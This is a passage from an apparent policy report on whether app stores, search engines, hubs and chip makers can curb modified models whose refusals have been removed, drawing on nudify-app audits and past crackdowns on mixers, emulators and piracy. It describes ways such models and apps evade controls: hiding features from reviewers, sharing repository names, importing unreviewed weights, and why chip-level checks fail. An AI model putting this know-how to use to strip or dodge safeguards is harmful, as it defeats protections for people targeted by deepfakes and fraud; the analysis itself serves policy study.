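The April report describes January's result as more than 100 apps, but that figure counts listings (55 + 47 = 102). Because 38 apps were in both stores, there were 64 different apps. April's counts of 18 and 20 also add up to 38, but that total is unrelated to January's overlap.

The researchers' search methods changed between audits, so the drop from 102 listings to 38 and the rise to 135 apps don't show whether the stores got better or worse. In April the researchers tested only what a few searches returned, without a list from CNBC. In October they added broad terms such as "AI photo editor" and "AI video generator", which bring up popular general-purpose tools. Those tools probably explain why average revenue per app was about $29 million in October, compared with $1.8 million in January.

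The download and revenue figures, which come from the analytics firm AppMagic, cover all uses of these apps, from animating a holiday photo to undressing a classmate. Several apps appear in more than one audit, so adding the three totals would count them more than once. Sherman (2026) writes in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* that Apple and Google made $3.9 billion from the apps, but that figure is the apps' revenue. The stores take up to 30% of in-app purchases, so their share would be at most about $1.2 billion, plus whatever they earned from advertisements.

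The definition of a nudify app is also disputed. The audits include apps that will put a woman in a bikini but won't show her naked. They also include some apps that the researchers couldn't test without paying, but that had suitable templates in their menus. According to EconoTimes, Apple objected to the label for some of the editing apps. The October report doesn't specify how many of the 135 apps can produce full nudity.

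In a narrower test, researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tried 155 face-swap apps from the two stores by hand, according to the news site Indicator. They could make deepfake nudes with 109 of them (70%), and another 16 blocked only some of their attempts.

### What the companies removed

In January Apple said it had removed 28 of the apps, though the Tech Transparency Project could confirm only 27. Google removed 31. These removals left roughly 19 apps on the App Store and 24 on Google Play. Android Authority found that Apple had removed DreamFace, an image and video generator, while Google still offered it. *Dozens of nudify apps found on Google and Apple’s app stores* (Bonifield, 2026) reports that Apple later restored two of the 28 apps.

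By late September, Apple had removed 25 of the apps in the October audit, at most 41% of the 61 or more that the researchers had found on its store. Google had removed six, at most 12% of the 51 or more found on its store. The removals came about two weeks before the researchers asked Apple for comment, so the companies may have found some of the apps themselves or acted on other complaints. Tate (2026) reports in *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action* that in July San Francisco's city attorney had sent both companies cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps. Apple removed several apps after that, according to Pal (2026) in *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone*.

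Some developers changed their apps and kept them in the stores. When the researchers repeated their tests for the April audit, DreamFace and two other apps that had produced nudes in January no longer did, although all three still produced a bikini picture. The developer of another app, Uncensored AI, said he hadn't known that Grok, the model it used, could produce such extreme images. He tightened the moderation settings, changed the app's name and raised its age rating to 18+.

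Removing an app from a store stops new downloads but doesn't delete the app from phones that already have it. In October the researchers found that apps Apple and Google had taken down still worked on the test phones.

### Apps that hid their purpose from reviewers

The audits probably missed many apps, because some developers hide the sexual features from anyone who finds the app through a search. Bot Mutiny's *Nudify Apps Network* (2026) summarises a WIRED investigation into one such network. A typical app was presented as a tool for turning pet photos into portraits. After installation, it sent a server details such as the user's language and how the user had found the app. Depending on those details, the server delivered either the harmless version or a generator of sexual deepfakes. Clicking a Facebook or Instagram advertisement before installing the app seems to have been one way to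 get the explicit version. A store reviewer who opened the app directly would probably have seen only the pet portraits.

WIRED counted more than 400 connected apps and web domains. Sherman calls them all apps, which makes the network's presence in the stores look larger than the count supports. Apple removed 19 apps, according to AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (2026).

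Apple had already changed its rules on 16 October, three days after the Tech Transparency Project asked it about the third audit. *Apple verschärft App-Store-Regeln gegen Nudify-Apps und KI-Deepfakes* (Rechsteiner, 2026) describes the two main changes. Under rule 1.2, apps with user-generated content must now prevent and remove intimate images made without consent, including those made with AI. Under a new rule, 2.5.19, Apple can remove an app that hides a harmful feature until it has passed review, and can expel its developer. The new rule may deter developers with a reputation to protect, but it will do less to stop people who can register again under another name, and reviewers still have to find the hidden feature.

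### Apps that run a model on the phone

Most of the nudify apps in these audits appear to run their models on remote servers. They sell credits, limit free videos per day or ask users to upload a photo, which makes sense if the developer pays for the computing. One app, Uncensored AI, warned users that xAI, the company behind Grok, might process their pictures. The audits therefore show how well the stores enforce their rules, but they provide only indirect evidence about offline models.

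Many recent phones have enough memory to run a model with 4 billion parameters, which takes up about 2.5 GB at roughly 4.9 bits per weight. Draw Things, an image generator that Apple first accepted in 2022, runs on the device and can import model files downloaded elsewhere. PocketPal AI, a chat app that both Apple's and Google's stores have carried, can open a GGUF file already on the phone. Users of either app can therefore load a modified model that no store reviewer has seen.

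Apple's and Google's bans on nudify apps mainly concern what an app produces or claims to do. Google Play, for example, prohibits apps that claim to undress people. A general chat app that opens whatever file the user chooses makes no such claim. Apple's rule against hidden features doesn't fit such an app well either, since a developer can show reviewers the import button and describe what it does.

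Rule 1.2 might give Apple more room to act. Its older conditions, which IT之家's *苹果App Store新规落地，AI深度伪造迎来最严审核* (2026) reprints, suit apps where people post things for others to see. They require a filter, a way to report offensive posts, and a way to exclude the users responsible. When someone generates pictures alone and offline, nobody else sees them or can report them. But the rule now also includes a duty to prevent intimate images made without consent. If Apple applied that duty to private use, the developer would have to check every picture with a guard model or stop users from importing models.

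The removals in the audits were all for undressing people or showing them in sexualised ways, and none was for letting users load their own models. This is weak evidence that the stores accept apps that import models, because the researchers weren't looking for them. If Apple banned model imports, the ban would probably restrict iPhone users more than a block in llama.cpp would restrict laptop users, since few iPhone users can install a fork from outside the store. People who already had the app could keep using it offline, whereas users of the removed nudify apps depend on the developer to keep a server running.

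### Installing software from outside the stores

Android users have always been able to install apps from websites or rival stores, a practice known as sideloading. Google is now making this harder for apps by unidentified developers. Since 30 September 2026, it has required apps from participating stores in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand to come from a verified developer, according to *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here* (Keverenge, 2026). *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Google plans to expand the scheme worldwide from January 2027 and that it will eventually cover every source of apps.

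According to Keep Android Open, a campaign against the scheme, developers must pay a fee, accept Google's terms, show government identification, prove that they hold the key that signs their apps, and list the apps' identifiers. Keverenge describes an "advanced flow" through which people can still install unregistered apps, so the campaign's claim that there will be "no opt-out" is wrong, at least for users. Google has deliberately made this route inconvenient. The requirement applies only to certified devices, which leaves out phones running versions of Android that Google hasn't approved.

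F-Droid, the best-known store for free and open-source Android apps, is one of the scheme's main critics and has called it an "existential threat". F-Droid compiles most of its apps from public source code and signs many of them with its own key. It can't make hundreds of volunteer developers register with Google, and registering other people's apps as its own would be awkward. F-Droid is still developing its store app, though. *F-Droid's biggest update in a decade is coming despite Google's sideloading crackdown* (Mehta, 2026) describes a complete rewrite that makes apps easier to find.

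Google verifies who made an app but doesn't check which models the app opens, so a registered developer can offer a front end that loads any GGUF model, including a modified one. If Google decided to ban such front ends, the scheme would let it block a developer's apps from every source, not only Google Play. Casual users might then give up, but experienced ones could use the advanced flow or install the app from a computer with a cable.

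Apple has more control over iPhones. Even where the law makes it allow other stores, as in the European Union, it checks each app before people can install it. IT之家 reports that Apple has extended its ban on apps that facilitate human trafficking or exploit children to these other channels. Its article doesn't mention Apple extending its rules on adult deepfakes in the same way.

Apple is much less strict on the Mac. A developer who distributes a program outside the App Store normally sends it to Apple for notarisation, an automatic check for malware and faulty signatures. When someone first opens the downloaded program, the Mac checks for Apple's approval and blocks the program if there is none, but the owner can override this in the system settings. Apple doesn't review what the program is for, and a file of weights doesn't need notarisation because it isn't a program. Someone who compiles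 llama.cpp on their own Mac doesn't need Apple's approval either.

Apple could withdraw approval from a front end such as LM Studio, which would make it hard for beginners to install. But this would also affect everyone who uses LM Studio with ordinary models, and Apple would be using a security check to enforce a rule about content.

Windows and Linux have even fewer restrictions. Windows may warn people about an unfamiliar program, but on most home computers they can dismiss the warning. Administrators of some work and school computers allow only approved programs. No single company approves software for Linux, and users can get it from many sources or compile it themselves. An app store's ban on a runtime would therefore mainly affect phones, but the more capable modified models need the memory of a laptop or desktop.

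### What search engines can hide

A search engine can remove a page from its results, rank it lower or refuse to sell advertisements for it. Removal has the strongest effect, since nobody can then find the page through that search engine, but the page stays online and other search engines may still list it. A page that is ranked lower stays in the results, but fewer people will click on it. A ban on advertisements affects only sites that pay for publicity, and they can still appear in the ordinary results.

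There is some evidence that demotion changes what people see. In July 2024, Google said its ranking changes that year had reduced exposure to explicit images by more than 70% in searches for fake sexual pictures of a named person. The figure comes from Google and covers only its own results, so it doesn't show how many people went directly to a deepfake site or used another search engine. It also concerns finished images rather than the tools that make them.

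Google has enforced its advertising rules less reliably. 404 Media's *App Stores Push Users Toward Nudify Apps, New Research Shows* notes that in 2024 its reporters found sponsored results for undressing apps in Google's web search, which Google's rules prohibited. The April and October audits found similar advertisements inside both app stores. Refusing these advertisements should be easier than judging every search result, because the company takes the advertiser's money and can check the app first. The audits did not measure how many downloads came from advertisements, so it is unknown how much traffic the apps would lose.

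Searches within the app stores offer the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison. In April, people could search for "nudify", "undress", "deepnude" and "deepfake" in both stores. By the October audit, Apple and Google were blocking all four terms, and Apple was also blocking "AI NSFW". The researchers still found 135 apps through the other terms, such as "face swap" and "AI kiss".

Blocking the search terms may still have reduced use of the apps. An audit in which researchers try 14 terms doesn't capture the teenager who types "nudify", gets no results and gives up. The accounts used in October also belonged to a supposed 13-year-old, so the audit can't show whether adults met the same blocks, although Google described its restriction as applying to its store. Measuring the effect would require download figures from before and after the change, both for the affected apps and for similar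 apps that people find through other words. Researchers have made such comparisons for blocked piracy websites, but the Tech Transparency Project's audits don't include one.

Modified models are harder for search engines to demote than nudify sites. A search engine can demote a whole website that exists to make fake nude images, but most modified models share a website with millions of ordinary ones, and demoting all of Hugging Face would hide those too. The search engine would have to identify individual pages, perhaps by looking for words such as "uncensored" and "abliterated", and makers could then choose less obvious names. Refusing advertisements for modified models would achieve almost nothing, since hardly anyone pays to advertise a free file.

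### Why a repository's name is enough

People who want a modified model often don't need a search engine. A model's address on Hugging Face is the site's address followed by the account and repository names. Anyone who sees those two names in a forum post can enter the address in a browser or use the names in llama.cpp's download command, even if Google has removed every mention of the model from its results.

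The names are short enough to share in a chat message, a video or a screenshot. Search engines don't control any of these, the commands in applications' READMEs, or the search box in LM Studio.

After a hub deletes a repository, someone can post the address of another copy on a forum. If that copy is on a file-sharing network, the post can include a fingerprint of the file, which a user's software can use to find other people who have the file and to check that the download is complete.

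Search engines therefore have the most influence over people who don't yet know what to search for. Someone who searches for "AI without restrictions" may click on whatever comes first, and a search engine could put an ordinary chatbot there instead of a guide to modified models. Once that person has joined a forum where others recommend models by name, changing the search results will make little difference.

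## What crackdowns on other copied software did to its use

Nobody has measured how many people run modified models on their own computers before and after a restriction. Researchers have made this comparison for other things that are easy to copy or replace, including a tool that hides cryptocurrency payments, pirate video sites and shops selling counterfeit software. In some cases most of the activity stopped, and in others users quickly switched to a rival, so the results don't support the claim that pressure only creates forks or moves people elsewhere.

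### Sanctions on Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash is a cryptocurrency mixer, a tool that hides who is paying whom. On Ethereum, the blockchain where people use it most, anyone can look up every payment. A user puts a fixed amount, such as 1 ETH (Ethereum's currency), into a shared pool and keeps a secret code. They can later withdraw the same amount to a new address by proving they have a valid code, without revealing which deposit it belongs to. If 1,000 people have each put in 1 ETH, an observer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching a withdrawal to the right person. The tool therefore offers more privacy when more people use it.

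Tornado Cash, a service that makes cryptocurrency payments harder to trace, runs on programs stored on the blockchain. Its developers gave up the power to change these programs in 2020, so nobody could switch them off. On 8 August 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions that banned Americans from dealing with Tornado Cash, alleging that people had used it to launder more than $7 billion. Its main websites went offline, some cryptocurrency exchanges blocked payments linked to it, and major wallet apps disabled its interface or showed warnings. GitHub removed the source code but restored it the following month, after the Treasury confirmed that people could still publish it. The programs on the blockchain kept running throughout.

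Use of Tornado Cash still fell sharply after the sanctions. In *Regulating Decentralized Systems*, a 2024 staff study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues found that its average weekly deposits on Ethereum fell from 1,184 to 307 and withdrawals from 1,093 to 341, a combined drop of 72%. Activity was still low when their data ended in December 2023.

*The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) reports that Tornado Cash deposits on Ethereum and two other blockchains fell by more than 90% within a month. For Ethereum, the paper starts from an average of more than 3,800 deposits a week before the sanctions, but that can't be the average for the whole pre-sanctions period. The paper's table lists only 201,751 Ethereum deposits up to June 2025. At 3,800 a week, users would have reached that total in about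 a year, but Tornado Cash had been running for more than two and a half years before the sanctions. The 3,800 figure probably describes a busy period, so 72% is the better estimate of the long-term fall.

The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. Cristodaro and colleagues' weekly counts show no recovery by June, although they mention a limited one in their abstract. Three months is a short time, but the result suggests that users don't automatically return when a restriction ends.

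The amount of money in the pools changed much less than the number of transactions. Brownworth and colleagues found that users rushed to withdraw at first, but the pools gradually refilled. All except the one for 100 ETH deposits held more on average after the sanctions than before. In Cristodaro and colleagues' table, deposits minus withdrawals come to about 148,000 ETH in June 2025, compared with a little over 200,000 before the sanctions. This contradicts their statement that the Ethereum pools lost over two-thirds of their value within 18 months and kept shrinking.

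Someone with a lot of money to hide could therefore still get considerable privacy. *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022) found that 487 addresses deposited $62.6 million in the first eight weeks after the sanctions, an average of about $129,000 each. Only 75 of those addresses had used Tornado Cash before, though an existing user can easily create a new one. The sanctions put off many users, but money laundering may have fallen much less than the number of transactions.

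Nobody knows how many Tornado Cash users went elsewhere. *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* shows only a tiny rise in August 2022 at one smaller mixer. Cristodaro and colleagues left out copies of Tornado Cash, couldn't observe private swaps, and had no similar unsanctioned mixer for comparison. The 72% therefore measures a fall in the use of Tornado Cash, not necessarily in the use of mixers overall.

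Tornado Cash also depended on computers run by block builders, companies that assemble Ethereum's transactions into batches and can leave out any they don't want. Brownworth and colleagues found that some large builders began excluding Tornado Cash transactions after a court upheld the sanctions in August 2023. Two builders then supplied over half of the batches that included Tornado Cash transactions. These batches tended to earn lower fees, so the two builders had no obvious financial reason to supply them, and Brownworth and colleagues attribute their choice to principle. If those two had also refused, payments through Tornado Cash would probably have become much slower.

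### Yuzu, its successors and youtube-dl

Yuzu was a free emulator that let people play Nintendo Switch games on a computer. In March 2024 its developer, Tropic Haze, settled a lawsuit with Nintendo for $2.4 million and closed the project's code repositories, websites, Discord server and Patreon page, according to Game Developer (2024). The founder of Ryujinx, the other leading Switch emulator, shut it down later that year after Nintendo approached him. He lived in Brazil, which some people had expected to protect him, according to Read Only Memo's *And then there were none, as a Nintendo 'threat' drives Ryujinx offline*.

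In May 2024, GitHub removed 8,535 repositories containing versions of the Switch emulator Yuzu in response to a single notice from Nintendo. Video Games Chronicle's *Nintendo takes down more than 8,500 clones of Switch emulator Yuzu* quotes GitHub as explaining that it treated the whole network alike because the reported network had more than 100 repositories and Nintendo alleged that most or all of the forks infringed its rights equally. This makes copies easy to remove, but only if people made them with GitHub's fork button. Someone who downloads the code and uploads it as a new project starts a separate network.

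New projects soon continued the work, and in February 2026 Nintendo sent notices about every Switch emulator on GitHub (Android Authority, 2026). *Nintendo just went nuclear on Switch emulators (again)* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that seven more notices in August led to the removal of over 400 repositories, 311 of them in the network of Suyu, a successor to Yuzu. *Nintendo’s Latest Volley Of DMCA Takedowns Wipes Over 200 Nintendo Switch Projects* (Parker, 2026) describes another round in November.

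Some successors to the Switch emulators Yuzu and Ryujinx kept up with new games. Palumbo's *Nintendo Once Again Brings DMCA Hammer Down on Switch Emulators* reports that Metroid Prime 4, a major Nintendo release, was playable on them immediately. But the forks had inherited nearly finished software. HotHardware's *Nintendo Goes Nuclear On Switch Emulators With 400+ GitHub Takedowns* reports that almost the entire Switch library was playable or close to it before Yuzu and Ryujinx closed.

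The newer Switch 2 console is a better test of whether developers can make progress under pressure. In October 2026, PlayGround.ru's *Эмулятор Eden скоро получит поддержку игр с Nintendo Switch 2* reported that Eden, a Yuzu fork, would soon support Switch 2 games. TechSpot's *Nintendo tried to kill Switch emulation* (2026) reports that developers have begun running these games on PCs with the help of AI. AI tools may therefore be making it easier to replace developers who leave.

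Nintendo's pressure stopped some of the work. After the February notices, the lead developers of two successors, Citron and Ryubing, withdrew. Citron disappeared, and Ryubing's remaining contributors planned only basic maintenance, according to Indie-Games.eu. Other forks had already become inactive. Eden survived by moving to its own server, where its source code and ready-made Android versions were still available a few weeks later. Android Authority's *Switch emulator Eden is surviving life after Nintendo kicked it off GitHub* (2026) adds that Eden's developers expected hosting to become expensive and asked for donations.

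None of these reports measures how many people use the emulators. Most of the 8,535 repositories were probably copies made with one click and never changed, so their removal is weak evidence about use. Eden's survival is good evidence that people who look for an emulator can still find one, but it doesn't show how many stopped looking.

There is even less evidence on youtube-dl, a free program that downloads videos from YouTube and other sites. GitHub removed it in October 2020 after the US record industry complained that it got around YouTube's copy protection, and restored it 24 days later, once the project had removed tests that referred to copyrighted songs. There are no reliable figures for use before and after, and the removal was too short to reveal a lasting effect. Much of the development later moved to a fork called yt-dlp, but the removal need not have caused this. The original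 project had become slow to release updates, which users need because a downloader can stop working whenever YouTube changes its site.

### Blocking one pirate site or many

Studies of video piracy have better data on users because they track the same people's browsing before and after a crackdown. In June 2011, German police shut down kino.to, a site that linked to pirated films and television. *Catch Me if You Can* (Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert, 2018) compared 5,000 internet users in Germany with 15,000 in France, Italy and Britain. Kino.to had received 79% of visits to pirate streaming sites in Germany, but its closure reduced German visits to pirate sites by only 4.5%.

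After the kino.to shutdown, its users cut their visits to piracy sites by about 27%. Their visits would have fallen by at least 79% if they had not switched to other sites, so they replaced roughly two-thirds of the lost visits. Six months later, one existing rival and one new site each had about a third of the market, and 17 smaller sites shared the rest. *Online Copyright Enforcement, Consumer Behavior, and Market Structure*, an earlier version of the study by Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert, describes the fall in piracy as short-lived.

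In Britain, courts ordered internet providers to block one piracy site in 2012, 19 more in 2013 and another 53 in 2014. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) compared people who had often visited the blocked sites with people who rarely or never had, because any effect of the blocks should have been larger among frequent visitors. After the 2014 blocks, each extra monthly visit someone had made to the blocked sites was associated with a 1% larger rise in their use of paid streaming.

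| Crackdown | Visits to remaining pirate sites | Use of legal services |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2011: kino.to shut down | Up, replacing most of the lost visits | No clear change |
| Britain, 2012: The Pirate Bay blocked | Up | No lasting rise |
| Britain, 2013: 19 sites blocked | Down at file-hosting sites, but not at torrent sites | Up by a similar amount to 2014 |
| Britain, 2014: 53 sites blocked | Down | Paid streaming up 7–12% |
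| Brazil, 2015: MegafilmesHD shut down | Up 20% at similar sites | Netflix visits up 6% |

The German and British studies both found that removing one leading site does little to reduce piracy. Danaher and colleagues think the larger blocks worked because they made piracy less convenient. Many users already know another site if one disappears, but when 53 disappear together, they have to find an unfamiliar site, learn how it works and risk downloading malware, so a paid service may seem less trouble.

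But legal streaming options changed along with the number of sites. Netflix reached Britain in January 2012, just before the first block, and was much better known by 2014. German viewers had no such subscription service in 2011. The Brazilian case suggests that having a legal alternative matters. *From Bootleg to Binge* (Danaher, Hersh and Smith, 2025) found that shutting down a single popular site moved many users to other pirate sites but also increased their use of Netflix. The film industry partly funds the research programme behind the study, though the finding that many users moved to other pirate sites hardly favours the industry.

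For modified models, whether a crackdown reduces use matters more than whether it increases sales of alternatives. TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Decreases Internet Traffic, Research Finds* describes a study in which blocking pirate sites reduced internet traffic without clearly increasing the use of paid video services. Some people may have watched less, although total traffic is an indirect measure of piracy.

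It is unclear how long these effects last. The British study followed people for only three months after each full set of blocks. Later research found that blocks in India and Brazil raised legal viewing by 3–8% but also sent more people to unblocked pirate sites, according to Complete Music Update's *New study says web-blocking drives people from piracy to legit sites* (2024). TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds* notes that nobody had yet studied whether the gains persisted.

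News coverage of a crackdown can also increase piracy. In Germany, people who had never used kino.to but clicked on news about its closure increased their visits to pirate sites by about 35%. Aguiar and colleagues trace this mainly to articles that named other sites or suggested that viewers faced no legal risk. Some of those readers may already have been looking for free films, so the articles may not have caused the whole increase. Still, people could similarly learn that modified models exist, and where to find them, from news that a hub has deleted a well-known one.

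### Cutting off card payments to counterfeiters

Sellers of counterfeit goods can replace a website quickly, but they struggle to replace a bank. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) tracked 40 sales networks over two years, most of them selling counterfeit drugs or software, and used test orders to find out which bank took the money. Brand owners also placed test orders and reported the results to card companies such as Visa, which could fine a bank that kept serving the seller.

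A new web address cost a few dollars and took minutes to set up, but a new bank could take weeks to find. The old bank might also keep money it had held back to cover refunds, in many cases more than $1 million.

In late 2011 a large software company began reporting every network that sold counterfeit software and each new bank account those networks opened. Complaints about drug sellers were less thorough. After an account stopped appearing, the researchers recorded what happened to their next order.

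| Next order | Drugs, no complaint | Drugs, after a complaint | Software, no complaint | Software, after a complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 49 (35%) | 3 (9%) | 18 (41%) | 2 (13%) |
| Went through another bank | 66 (47%) | 25 (78%) | 18 (41%) | 8 (50%) |
| No further order succeeded | 26 (18%) | 4 (13%) | 8 (18%) | 6 (38%) |

Drug sellers usually found another bank after a complaint. Software sellers were more often unable to take further payments, but the 38% figure comes from only 16 accounts. The sellers' own statements are better evidence. One network told its advertisers it was closing until it could find a new bank, and a member of a Russian-language forum wrote that all the counterfeit software networks had closed. One of the researchers told Krebs on Security (2012) that the campaign had shut down almost the whole trade and a couple of networks had survived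 by dropping the company's products.

The data end in mid-2012, so they can't show whether the software trade stayed closed. Some sellers were already adapting. Fourteen drug networks phoned customers to check their orders, which made test purchases harder. McCoy (2016) later described payment processors that shared blacklists of suspected investigators and rejected their orders.

The study also measured sales rather than use. A customer who could no longer buy counterfeit software might have bought a genuine copy, downloaded a free pirated one or gone without. Free copies involve no payment, so the card companies had no influence over them.

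### What decides whether use falls

These cases suggest that the outcome depends heavily on what a copy still needs after someone has obtained it.

| Target | Live network or service | Updates | Money | Other users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado Cash | Yes | Few | Transaction fees | Yes, for privacy |
| Switch emulator | No | For new games | Donations help | No |
| youtube-dl | Yes, the video site | Often | No | No |
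| Pirate video site | Yes | New links | Advertising | Yes, to upload files |
| Counterfeit seller | Yes | New stock | Card payments | Paying customers |
| Downloaded model file | No | No, but better models appear | No | No |

When software depends on a live network, other companies have repeated chances to refuse service to its users. Tornado Cash's programs survived the crackdown, but its users still needed websites, exchanges and block builders. A drop in use is worse for a tool that needs many users, because each person who leaves makes it less useful to those who stay.

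Copied software that needs money is most vulnerable to restrictions when only a few companies can supply that money and replacing them is expensive. Restrictions take effect more slowly on software that needs updates. One capable team can release updates for everyone, as Eden's developers do, so closing ten of eleven projects may hardly affect users who find the eleventh.

The breadth of the crackdowns also helps explain the results. Blocking 53 pirate sites worked better than blocking one, and complaints against every software seller worked better than scattered complaints against drug sellers. In both cases, the broader action left people with fewer easy alternatives. An acceptable legal option probably helped too.

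The fall in Tornado Cash's use may owe as much to personal risk as to the missing websites, or more, but the studies can't separate the two effects. Americans who used it could face penalties. Every deposit was visible on a public blockchain, so an exchange could see that a customer's money had passed through the mixer and refuse it.

### How much of this applies to a model file

A model on a private computer is harder to restrict than any of these targets. It needs no network, payments or other users, and running it offline leaves no public record, so even a law against using it would be difficult to enforce the way the Tornado Cash sanctions were enforced.

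The Tornado Cash case is therefore a poor guide to copies that people already have. It is more relevant to chatbot websites and Telegram bots that run modified models, because pressure on hosting and payment companies could reduce their use much as sanctions reduced the use of Tornado Cash. The evidence on counterfeit software also applies to these services, and to people who sell custom models, as Civitai's loss of card payments has partly shown.

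The piracy studies are most relevant to people who don't yet have a copy. Removing a model from Hugging Face alone resembles blocking The Pirate Bay, since other hubs carry many of the same models. Removing it from several hubs and from Ollama's registry in the same week would leave beginners with fewer familiar places to look. But the piracy blocks covered whole websites, which would be too broad for a hub that mostly holds ordinary models. In *The Benefits and Costs of Website-Blocking Legislation*, Marcus, Bogucki and Griffith (2026) warn that even blocks aimed at pirate sites carry a substantial risk of unintended harm.

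Some users of modified models might also switch to a lawful substitute, as some people switched from piracy to Netflix. Someone who wants a violent scene for a novel may be satisfied with an ordinary model that refuses less often, but people who want instructions for fraud have no lawful substitute and are more likely to keep searching. A restriction could therefore reduce total use while barely affecting the most harmful uses.

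The emulators are the closest match to modified models, because anyone can copy them and they keep working offline. They also suggest how modified models might age. An old emulator still plays old games, and an old model can still do everything it could when someone downloaded it. A model that can write convincing scam messages today will be able to write the same messages in five years, though newer models may be more capable by then.

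As modified models become outdated, some users return to hubs and registries, where a restriction can affect them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the people with a modified model look for a new one in any six-month period, regardless of when they last switched. If hubs and registries stopped supplying such models, half of these people would notice within six months and three-quarters within a year. They wouldn't all stop using modified models, because they could keep their old one, find a new one elsewhere or modify a newly released ordinary model with a tool such as Heretic. Modifying a model this way is much quicker than adding support for a new console to an emulator.

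Many users may not care about having the newest model. Many of the web applications in Lin and colleagues' 2025 study offered MythoMax, a 2023 model popular for role-play. An old model is often good enough for stories or sexual images, so restrictions on new copies would probably affect people who want those less than people who need the latest capabilities, for example to find flaws in software.

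## What hardware makers could enforce

Even a model that runs offline needs a chip. Chip makers also write the drivers, the programs that let other software use the chip, so they could add a restriction before a machine reaches its owner. Nvidia tried this on consumer graphics cards in 2021, though its target was cryptocurrency mining.

### Nvidia's limit on mining

In early 2021, Ethereum paid people to do huge numbers of repetitive calculations, known as mining. Graphics cards do this well, so miners were buying cards that Nvidia had made for gamers. That February, Nvidia announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* that the drivers for a new card, the RTX 3060, would detect "specific attributes" of Ethereum's mining algorithm and cut mining speed by about half. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to limit mining on the card, since it was launching a separate line of cards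 for miners.

The RTX 3060's mining limiter required a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the card's built-in firmware, according to Legit Reviews' *Mistake Enables Full GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining*. This should have stopped people from installing an altered driver. But the next month Nvidia itself released a test driver without the complete limiter, as AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* reports. The handshake couldn't prevent this because it could confirm that a driver came from Nvidia, but not that it worked as Nvidia intended. Mining speed rose from 25 million calculations a second to between 45 and 50 million, according to Notebookcheck. Nvidia said it had included internal development code by mistake and withdrew the driver, but people could still download copies elsewhere.

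Nvidia then put an updated limiter on every card of that generation except the RTX 3090. In August 2021, the mining software company NiceHash released a program that restored 70% of full mining speed. In May 2022 the program reached 100% on all but two models, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* (2022). The last two reached 90% later that month, as Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* reports. The contest ended that September, when Ethereum stopped using mining.

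The limiter therefore held for a little over a year, though it weakened during that time. It probably made the cards less attractive to miners at first, but none of these reports measures who bought them. Once NiceHash found a way around it, other miners only had to install a program to do the same.

A similar limit would bother people who run models much less than it bothered miners, whose income depended on speed. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip has to read all the weights from memory for each token. The RTX 3060 can read about 360 GB a second, so a 4.9 GB model can produce at most about 73 tokens a second (360 ÷ 4.9). Half that speed is still several times faster than most people read.

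### Why a modified model looks the same to a chip

Every Ethereum miner had to run the same algorithm, because the network accepted only its results. Nvidia's driver could look for that one pattern of work. Language models also do mostly one kind of work, multiplying numbers by large tables of weights, but ordinary and modified models do it in the same way. If x is the list of numbers that represents the text at some point in the calculation, W a table in the original model and W′ the same table after someone has removed the refusals, the chip computes:

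original: y = Wx

modified: y = W′x

Applying a weight table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns takes about 16.8 million multiplications, whether the table comes from the original model or a modified one. Both versions read the same amount of memory and use about the same power. Only the numbers in the table differ. Keeping an adapter separate from the main model adds a few small matrix multiplications, but harmless adapters add them too.

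*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews twenty ways of governing AI through hardware, including software that classifies a chip's work from signs such as power use and memory traffic. Such classifiers have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy on cloud systems where nobody was trying to hide anything. They were distinguishing training from other work, so the result gives no reason to think a classifier could tell two copies of the same model apart.

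Counting calculations doesn't help either. A model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion calculations per token, or 16 trillion for a 1,000-token answer. An RTX 3060 can do that many in under two seconds, so a cap low enough to prevent one answer would also prevent gaming. Ansari cites another researcher, Puri, who warns that limits low enough to catch small models would disrupt a lot of legitimate academic and business work.

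### What a check on the weights would need

The device would therefore have to identify which weights it is loading. A list of banned files would fail for the same reason it would in llama.cpp. The alternative is to accept only approved models, which takes four steps.

1. **Signing.** An approved publisher signs each model. As with a signature check in a runtime, everyone who makes or converts a model has to cooperate.
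2. **Identifying the weights.** A driver receives blocks of numbers and instructions for doing arithmetic with them. Nothing marks the numbers as a language model. The runtime could add a label, and Nvidia will employ llama.cpp's core team if its purchase of Hugging Face goes through, but a fork could leave the label out. This step therefore needs every user's cooperation. The driver could instead refuse all large multiplications with unsigned numbers, but that would also stop scientific programs, image editors and some games.
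3. **Enforcing the check.** The driver refuses unsigned models, and the owner must not be able to replace the driver. This requires a locked machine that starts only approved software, as a games console does. On Linux, the main drivers for AMD and Intel graphics chips are open source, so their owners can change them.
4. **Attestation.** The chip proves to someone else that the check is running. It measures its software when it starts and signs the result with a secret key from the factory. On an offline computer nobody receives this proof, so the step needs either the owner's cooperation or a chip that stops working when it hasn't reported for a while.

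Parts of the last two steps already exist in data centres. Nvidia fuses keys into its H100, a chip for AI servers, during manufacture. The chip checks that its firmware is genuine and can send signed reports about its state. This lets a company that rents the chip check that its data is protected from the cloud provider.

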